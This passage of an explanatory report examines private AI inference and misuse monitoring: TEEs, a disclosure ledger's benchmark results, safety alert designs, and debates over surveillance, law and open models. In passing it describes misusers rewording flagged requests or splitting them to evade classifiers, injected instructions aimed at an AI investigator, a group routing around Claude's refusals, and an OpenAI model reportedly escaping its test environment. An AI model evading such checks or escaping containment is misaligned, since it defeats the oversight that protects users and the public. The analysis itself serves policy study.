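The design also relies on the TEE hardware, the chip makers, and a review of the code by users or an auditor they trust. It doesn't cover information that leaks through timing, or what recipients do with data once they have it. The hardware assumption is a weak point, given the interposer attacks on TEEs.

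For the performance test, Shiina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, on an Nvidia H100 in a protected machine on Microsoft's cloud. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent attempted 723 tasks with CORDE and the same 723 in an otherwise similar protected setup without it:

| | Without CORDE | With CORDE |
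|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Calls to outside services per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |

CORDE added 0.44% to the average time per task. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, for a total of about 0.8 seconds per task, while the model spent most of the other two and a half minutes generating text. The percentage is low partly because the model was slow. If it had finished each task in 15 seconds, the same declarations would have added about 5%. Shiina and colleagues ran each setup only once, but confirmed that the agent made the same calls and gave the same answers in both.

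The researchers also compared the log with the requests that the simulated services received. All 13,402 requests matched a declaration, including the tool's name and the data sent to it. When they deliberately made the ledger fail, the requests didn't go out. One ledger could handle about 877 declarations per second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once.

These results show that, in this setup, a provider can log all of an agent's disclosures with little overhead. The results don't measure how well anyone would spot misuse, because AppWorld consists of everyday tasks and CORDE logs disclosures without evaluating them.

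### Auditing what comes out

Ma and colleagues suggest auditing outputs that the system reveals anyway. This suits an AI agent, though it doesn't help with a private chat. An agent sends searches, emails and orders to other people's computers, and in CORDE each of these must go through a declaration. A provider could place a classifier there, inside the TEE, to block an email that contains malware or a request that attacks someone's server. The recipient will see the content anyway, so the user loses little privacy from the check as long as the classifier reports nothing else.

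Auditing the agent's outgoing requests would miss harm that doesn't involve them. For example, someone can ask for malware and copy it from the screen. An attacker can also split outgoing requests into harmless pieces, just as with prompts. The auditor would then need to remember earlier requests, which again raises the question of where to store them.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

EFS works best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose API key has been stolen wants to know about it, and its security team has good reason to investigate the alert and report honestly. A company whose agent has started breaking into databases also wants to know.

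Some customers misuse the service themselves. The app studio that used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps had its own staff write the instructions. If such a company had EFS, the Safety Case would go to the people running the fraud. They could report that everything was in order, and Anthropic would have no text to check that against. They would also learn which requests were flagged and could reword them until they no longer were.

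Anthropic reduces this risk by offering EFS only to eligible organizations, and its real-time classifiers can still block individual requests. A hospital or a major bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals. But eligibility is judged for one organization at one point in time. It is weaker evidence about a subsidiary, a contractor or a company that resells its access, like the one that virus researchers in unsupported regions used to reach Claude.

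OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer better, because OpenAI receives the category and severity whatever the customer reports, and can then suspend the account. It still has to decide whether a customer with many cyberattack alerts is an attacker or a security firm. Either one will claim to be a security firm, and OpenAI can't check the text because only the customer has a copy.

CORDE would also warn a wrongdoer, because users can read every declaration as soon as the ledger has recorded it, before the provider receives the alert. A provider could ask for a delay to give investigators a few days' start, but a log that temporarily hid some entries would no longer guarantee that users see every disclosure.

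### Appeals without the text

OpenAI says customers can contest mistaken penalties by choosing to share the relevant text. This works for a company that was flagged for something harmless and is free to share it. A law firm may not be allowed to share a client's documents, even to save its account, so it would have to accept the penalty or break client confidentiality.

A dishonest customer might share an edited version. A provider could guard against this by keeping a hash of each exchange, made with a random string so that nobody could work out a short prompt from its hash by trying likely ones. The customer would keep the text and the string. When the customer appealed, the provider would hash what it received and compare the result with the stored hash. This would reveal any changes, but not whether the customer had left out other conversations that made the disputed one look worse.

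In CORDE's café demonstration, a second AI agent reads the conversation so that the provider doesn't have to. After the user finds the leaked number in the log, they send the provider a summary that omits the number. The provider then starts the agent inside the TEE, where it reads the saved conversation and works out that the instruction came from the web page. The agent writes a report without the number, and the ledger logs the report before the provider receives it.

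An agent of this kind could review appeals by reading the full conversation, including material that a law firm can't hand over, and sending the provider only a decision and the reasons for it. But the agent would be a language model, and a suspect may have written the text it judges and could have included instructions meant to fool it. The demonstration used one invented conversation, so it shows that such an investigation is possible but doesn't show that its findings are reliable. The user would also have to trust that the report contained no more than it needed to.

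### Updating a check that customers have already approved

In an attested system, someone has to examine each new version of the classifier before users accept it.

In CORDE, the user's app compares the hash of the inference service with a published value. The ledger also holds the keys to saved conversations and releases them only to an inference service whose hash matches the one configured in the ledger. After an update, the operator has to configure the ledger to accept the new version before anyone can reopen an old conversation.

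Part of the review can be automated. Shiina and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether the agent's code could send data out without declaring it, and it took under eight minutes to examine six blocks of code and the libraries they use. The program doesn't check some components, including the software that runs the model, and treats them as trusted. It also can't determine whether a new classifier is fair or accurate, or whether the classifier's definition of a cyberattack has expanded without notice.

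If the provider publishes its classifier so that customers can examine it, attackers can run it on their own computers and test requests until one passes. If the provider keeps it secret, customers know only that the program hasn't changed. An independent auditor could examine the program confidentially, which CORDE allows, but each urgent update would then have to wait for the audit or go into use before it.

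### New logs, new readers

A customer that moves from plain ZDR to EFS gives up some privacy, because EFS stores prompts and responses in full and plain ZDR keeps no record of them. Gogia notes that a system can't detect behavior over time without storing something.

An intruder who gets into the customer's cloud account could steal the logs stored there, and a court could demand them. The DeepLearning.AI commentary notes that in the copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because OpenAI had never kept their chats. When the commentary appeared, neither company had addressed whether logs on a customer's own servers could be demanded in a lawsuit against an AI provider.

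The most likely new reader is the employer. The people who type the prompts are usually employees, and their company's security team can now read whatever the system flags. Depending on the company's access rules, the team may be able to read the rest too. EFS protects the company's secrets from Anthropic but leaves employees' privacy up to the company. Anthropic presents the company's access as an extension of the monitoring that businesses already do to catch dishonest insiders, but an employee who asked Claude about a medical condition or a dispute with a manager might see it differently.

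CORDE gives the log to the individual user, who can see what the provider learned about them. If EFS did the same, employees could see which Safety Cases concerned them, but so could a dishonest employee whom the company was investigating.

### What anyone has measured

In their announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic explain why comparing requests should reveal more misuse, but neither gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. They also don't compare their new systems with the older method of storing text for human reviewers. By early December, EFS had been in public beta for less than two weeks.

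The closest measurements come from Min and colleagues, whose encrypted guardrails missed nearly all the attacks that developed over several messages. Private Safety Processing and EFS are supposed to catch such attacks, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers may be much better than the open ones Min and colleagues tested.

Child abuse images are an exception here as well. On 16 November OpenAI (2026) published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, which covers tests on prepared data and in live use, and performance across demographic groups. It also covers precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, which the example with 10,000 false alerts illustrated. A similar account of EFS would report the number of Safety Cases that customers had confirmed and the number they had dismissed.

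Confirmed cases would still give no information about the misuse that the system missed. To estimate how much it misses, a customer could hire testers to run a mock attack through the customer's own account, over several weeks and many sessions, and see whether a Safety Case appeared. The testers would know which requests belonged to the attack, and no one would have to read anyone else's requests.

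## Should an AI provider be able to read what users send?

The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 are based on two assumptions, that an AI provider should look for misuse and that it can do so without its staff reading customers' text. Some privacy advocates reject the first, and people who work on catastrophic misuse or child protection have reasons to doubt the second.

### Watching models instead of users

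In October 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal and now runs the private chatbot Confer. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports his case against the way AI companies look for misuse. It has four premises:

1. The companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers.
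2. Doing this to everyone is mass surveillance, on a larger scale than any before it.
3. People confide in chatbots because a chat feels private, so the companies collect unusually intimate material.
4. The companies could monitor their models for bad tendencies instead.

The first premise roughly matches how the companies describe their ordinary services, but it doesn't fit customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because staff normally can't review those customers' text.

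A defender of monitoring could object to the word "surveillance" because users agree to the checks when they sign up. But de Mello Barreto (2025) notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that companies usually get this consent through their privacy policies, and that critics often question whether that is legally enough. Consent may also matter to Marlinspike, who tentatively prefers consent-based surveillance to the centralized kind, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*.

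The intimacy of chats could also be a reason to keep the records but protect them by law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argues that police should need a warrant for chat logs, as it says they do for other private writing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants an "AI privilege" like the one that covers conversations with a lawyer. But legal protection can change after a user has written a chat, and it doesn't stop thieves. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) traces four ways a stored chat can get out: the provider refers it to the police, a government demands it, an opponent obtains it in a lawsuit, or someone steals it. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the demand for 20 million chats grew to more than 100 million within three months.

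Government demands are also growing. In August 2025, Altman put them at "double digits a year", according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content, 28 emergency requests and 620 requests for other data for the first half of 2026.

Monitoring the models is the weakest part of the argument. Marlinspike wants labs to train narrow models, each recognizing one kind of bad behavior, to check the general models. Cowen asked whether AI watching AI really counts as monitoring, and mentioned an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Marlinspike said it does.

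Even if it does, this kind of check looks for faults in the model, and a well-behaved model can still help a criminal. Claude did ordinary office work for the Moscow design bureau, for example, and a monitor would have had to read what the user wrote to find the plan to evade trade controls. Marlinspike's proposal could catch an agent that breaks into a database on its own initiative, but it would rely on the model's refusals to stop most human misuse.

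### Why the EFF distrusts the hardware

Confer keeps chats private with a trusted execution environment (TEE), but the EFF doubts that TEEs are good enough for private messages. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) makes this argument about AI features in apps such as WhatsApp. Secure messaging is meant to let only the participants see a conversation, and end-to-end encryption uses mathematics to protect that privacy. AI features that run on the phone are less of a worry, but those that need more computing power send the content to a company's server. Portnoy and Klosowski think that putting a TEE on that server doesn't resolve the conflict between AI and secure messaging.

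Portnoy and Klosowski acknowledge that nobody can guarantee what happens to a message once it reaches a phone. The recipient could paste it into a chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* says this would not strictly violate end-to-end encryption, though it might betray a confidence. An app that automatically passes messages to an AI is different because it makes that choice for everyone. EFF therefore wants system-level AI to require the user's opt-in consent before reading encrypted conversations, but the other people in the chat may not have agreed.

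Running the AI on the phone would avoid the server altogether. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg recommends this as the minimum for anyone who wants AI in their chats. But a phone can't run the largest models, so users would have to accept weaker help or none.

Knodel points out in conference slides that encryption gets its security from hard mathematical problems, while a TEE's security depends on its hardware design. The American Civil Liberties Union says a TEE's promise holds only if data doesn't leave the machine, the software is exactly what the user expects, and the user gets proof of both. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, agree that using a TEE isn't classical end-to-end encryption, but they consider it the closest equivalent available for a service that has to compute on a server.

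### The case for monitoring content

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, examine whether cloud companies should watch for dangerous uses of AI. They start from the limits of testing a model before release:

1. Developers can't find every dangerous ability in advance, because users later add tools, data and computing power.
2. Someone therefore has to look for misuse while people are using the models.
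3. Cloud companies can do this, because demanding AI work often runs on their machines.
4. They can inspect content narrowly enough to protect privacy.

Goemans and colleagues raise several of the objections themselves. The underlying model still limits what users can add to it, so testing the model remains important. Society can also protect likely targets, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. This could stop some attacks without anyone reading a prompt, but the researchers see it as a complement to monitoring because neither would catch everything.

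Their doubts about the last two premises are more serious. They consider three things a cloud company could monitor:

| What the company checks | How it could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's identity | It shows who has a legitimate reason for sensitive work | Critics say identity checks conflict with privacy rules |
| The content | An automated check keeps and inspects logs only when it detects particular misuse, such as developing a pathogen | Monitoring on this scale may not be legal or commercially viable |
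| The computing pattern | A long search for software flaws may use an unusual amount of computing | Heavy use may become too common to stand out |

Goemans and colleagues think the most promising approach is to combine content checks with signals such as a sudden rise in computing use. Suppose a content check wrongly flags one innocent customer in 1,000, and one in 100 has a sudden rise in computing use. If the two are unrelated, only one innocent customer in 100,000 will show both, and the company can clear that customer if their verified business explains the activity. But the two signals will often be related, since an honest security firm may regularly trigger both, so the company will depend heavily on knowing who its customers are.

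If the customer rents hardware to run its own model, the cloud company may not be able to see the content. Goemans and colleagues say that checking content there might need advances in confidential computing, the family of technologies that includes TEEs. They say researchers should find out whether cloud monitoring could work, and don't claim that it is ready for use.

### What child-protection law requires

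Child protection is a more established reason for a provider to see content. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, nearly 700 a day. The number of offenders is probably lower, since OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company reports both uploads of abuse material and requests for it, and bans the accounts. It also wants reports to include users' prompts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. A provider can't supply those prompts if it receives only a category and a severity.

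However, US law requires providers to report the material they find but not to look for it. De Mello Barreto quotes an appeals court as saying that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The difference matters because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If the government required companies to search, courts might treat those searches as government searches.

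As de Mello Barreto also points out, a company that must report what it finds, but doesn't have to look, can avoid filing reports if it stops looking or builds a service it can't look into. Meta reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but can't find them in encrypted WhatsApp messages.

De Mello Barreto instead proposes making AI companies keep certain records, as US banks have had to since 1970. The Supreme Court upheld the banking law partly because it covered specific kinds of transactions and the government needed legal process to get the records. Since a chat can reveal far more than a bank transfer, de Mello Barreto suggests tighter limits for AI. Automated systems would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, companies would delete the data after a set time, and police could not use it for lesser crimes. Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared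 their data.

Neither kind of law ensures that a company will act on what it sees. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted that the attacker had discussed the attack with ChatGPT and that the company had chosen not to alert the authorities. Supporters of monitoring can say that OpenAI could have given a warning only because it could see the chats, while opponents can reply that it saw them and gave none. Outsiders can't tell how typical the case was because, as Christakis says, almost nothing is public about when or how often companies refer chats to the police, or how often they are wrong.

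### The case that privacy and safety are compatible

Tetali, whose OpenAI team builds private infrastructure, argues that a provider doesn't have to choose between privacy and safety because the same infrastructure can improve both. In Tetali's view, automated safeguards don't need routine human access, and users can get technical guarantees about how a system handles their data. Tetali therefore rejects the beliefs that safety needs broad visibility into users' data and that privacy means giving up meaningful safeguards.

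In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI assistant inside a TEE. Christakis and Swire describe how moderation works there. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers in the TEE can also trigger a refusal. If someone keeps trying to get past the safeguards, the system temporarily blocks them. Meta never learns what the person asked or that the system refused.

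So privacy doesn't rule out all safeguards. But Incognito Chat gives up every safeguard that requires someone outside to know what happened, including warning the police. It also deletes each conversation when the user leaves, so, as with ZDR, it can't compare conversations. Christakis and Swire expect its classifiers to miss the same things as classifiers elsewhere.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing avoids some of these losses by sending the company an alert. This reduces privacy, but less than if staff read everything. In *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz acknowledges that Meta's service makes safety work by human reviewers harder, but he thinks Meta was right to build it.

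Privacy advocates can also object that Tetali's argument assumes monitoring is necessary. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't search private conversations won't be satisfied by proof that it searches them as promised.

### How much misuse only the text reveals

Providers have little reason to read what users send unless account details and traffic patterns miss more than a small share of serious misuse. They do miss some, since Anthropic's threat reports describe operations that the company understood only by reading what users had typed. The child-protection reports also suggest that providers sometimes need to see content, because traffic volume can't show what is in an image.

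Neither kind of evidence shows the share. A provider could estimate it by mixing a hundred past cases with innocent accounts, giving one team only the account data and another the text as well, and comparing how many of the cases each team found. This would still miss operations that nobody has detected. Neither company's threat reports include such a comparison.

The answer probably depends on the type of misuse. A spam campaign is visible from its volume, and a fraud ring may share payment details, but a single biologist asking about a toxin may look like any other scientist unless the provider can read the request. A provider could therefore need to read text to detect misuse in biology, but detect spam well enough without it.

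### Whether a search without a reader is surveillance

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as surveillance. A classifier in Incognito Chat refuses a request without reporting it, so no person or company learns anything about the user, and it is hard to call that surveillance. An automated system that reports a customer's name and a category of suspicion does disclose information about the customer, even if no human ever reads the text. What happens to the verdict therefore matters more than whether a person or a program reached it.

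Other parts of the disagreement are about facts. EFF predicts that without privacy protections people will hold back from asking chatbots about subjects such as abortion pills, protests or escaping an abusive partner. Christakis writes that hundreds of millions of people already confide in chatbots that aren't legally private, which seems to count against the prediction. But many of them may not know who can read their chats, or that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, as Constantin reports. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing what people ask before and after they learn about monitoring, and by checking whether it makes a difference if no human reads the text. No advocate on either side cites such an experiment.

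### How far to trust attestation

Two outside security companies have reviewed Meta's system. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that Meta fixed before launch. One of the eight could have let a dishonest operator of the underlying machine read protected memory by forging hardware descriptions. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that TEEs "aren't a silver bullet", because every input that attestation doesn't measure could become a weakness. NCC Group spent 115 working days on the message-summary feature and confirmed from the source code that it keeps no data. It also noted that users stay anonymous only if Meta doesn't collude with the outside company that relays their requests.

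The reviews show that experts can find and fix serious flaws, but also that a rich company with strong reasons to be careful had left eight of them. They can't show how many remain. The break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI show that a mistake in or around the protected software can let an attacker in.

dkg's objection is about who the attacker might be. He says confidential computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an operator as powerful as Meta, which owns the machines it would be attacking.

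Tetali also compares TEEs with a written policy, whereas the EFF compares them with end-to-end encryption, so both can be right. A TEE would be an improvement for people who use ordinary ChatGPT, because today they have only the company's promises. It gives weaker protection to WhatsApp users whose messages go to a TEE for a summary, since Meta couldn't undo the encryption they had before. Christakis and Swire draw a similar line between standalone chatbots, whose providers never promised that they couldn't read users' messages, and chatbots built into an encrypted messaging app.

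### Where misusers go

Strict monitoring may drive people who misuse AI to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unobserved. Goemans and colleagues think malicious users may switch as open models catch up, and de Mello Barreto says people can change models after a ban. Neither gives figures for how many people switch.

There is better evidence that switching is possible. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that matched OpenAI's much larger o3-mini by using more computation on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A model that does well on benchmarks like these may still be worse at planning a real attack.

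At least one group, the developers of the virus research platform, prepared to switch by building a route to a competitor's model. They did so to get around Claude's refusals, so their case doesn't show that people leave because a provider reads or stores their text.

Whether strict monitoring reduces harm depends on how much less capable the alternative model is. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a leading model. Light monitoring stops 40 of them, and the other 60 carry on. Under strict monitoring, 50 leave for an open model that the provider can't monitor. Of the 50 who stay, strict monitoring stops 30, and 20 carry on. Strict monitoring therefore leaves 40 fewer people misusing the leading model than light monitoring does, but it adds 50 people misusing the open one. It reduces total harm only if those 50 each do, on average, less than 80% as much harm as a person using the leading model.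 Nobody has measured the real numbers, and a provider can't collect them alone because it can't see what people do after they leave.

Cloud providers could still monitor some misusers who switch to large open models, since these models need expensive hardware that many people rent. They couldn't monitor those who own their machines. Honest customers may also leave for more private services, so a drop in traffic after a new monitoring rule wouldn't show that misusers had left.

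### What changes when the provider is part of the conversation

Governments and privacy advocates have argued about encrypted messages since the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI and Apple fought over access to an attacker's iPhone, and European governments have since debated whether messaging services should have to scan for child abuse images. Police say encryption keeps them from seeing evidence, a problem they call "going dark". Privacy advocates reply that any access built for the police weakens security for everyone. Signal (2024) argues that undermining a network in one place undermines it everywhere, so a law in Britain could endanger Belarusian exiles.

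Christakis and Swire give reasons to treat the chatbot dispute as the same as the older one over encryption. In both, a company chooses encryption, its users choose the service, and the state wants the company to keep the ability to read. Both also raise the question of whether the benefit to investigators justifies the harm to the great majority of users, who are of no interest to the police. Swire and two colleagues have argued that police exaggerate how much encryption hides from them, because they can now get many other kinds of evidence, such as location records, device data and cloud backups. That argument works well for investigating a known suspect, but less well for preventing an attack by someone nobody suspects yet, which is what AI providers say they need content for.

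A chatbot differs from WhatsApp mainly in that its provider runs the program that answers, whereas WhatsApp delivers messages from one person to another. Scanning encrypted messages means adding software to read them, which delivery doesn't require. A chatbot already has to process the user's words, so running a classifier beside it in the trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't expose them to any new party. Signal's objection to weakening encryption therefore has little force against a classifier that can only refuse requests. The objection is stronger against a classifier that reports to the company, because a government could demand that it report other things.

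The provider can also decline to help, which a messaging service can't do in the same way. WhatsApp can deliver or block a plan for an attack, but it doesn't write the plan. A model may be asked to write it, and can refuse without telling anyone.

Under US law, users can have less privacy because a provider handles their chats. Blockworks reports that Judge Sidney Stein gave chatbot conversations less protection than wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily disclosed" them to the provider. Communications law can still apply to chats. Stanford CIS (2026) points out that courts have for over 20 years treated exchanges between a person and a website's server as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. If a provider can't read a chat, it is less clear that the user has disclosed anything to it.

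A provider that is part of the conversation also takes on responsibility. When a chatbot gives someone harmful advice, the provider's own product wrote it, and families have sued OpenAI over deaths, arguing that it knew or should have known of the danger. Christakis and Swire observe that the more carefully a provider monitors, the more evidence it creates against itself. A provider that can't read its chats has much less evidence to hand over. It might choose private inference to avoid lawsuits as much as to protect users, and then spend little on the classifiers that run inside the private system.

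Christakis and Swire conclude that courts and regulators would have to hold such a provider responsible for its design. Before anyone uses the model, courts and regulators could examine what the classifiers are built to detect and how the model responds to dangerous requests, since there would be no conversations to examine afterwards.
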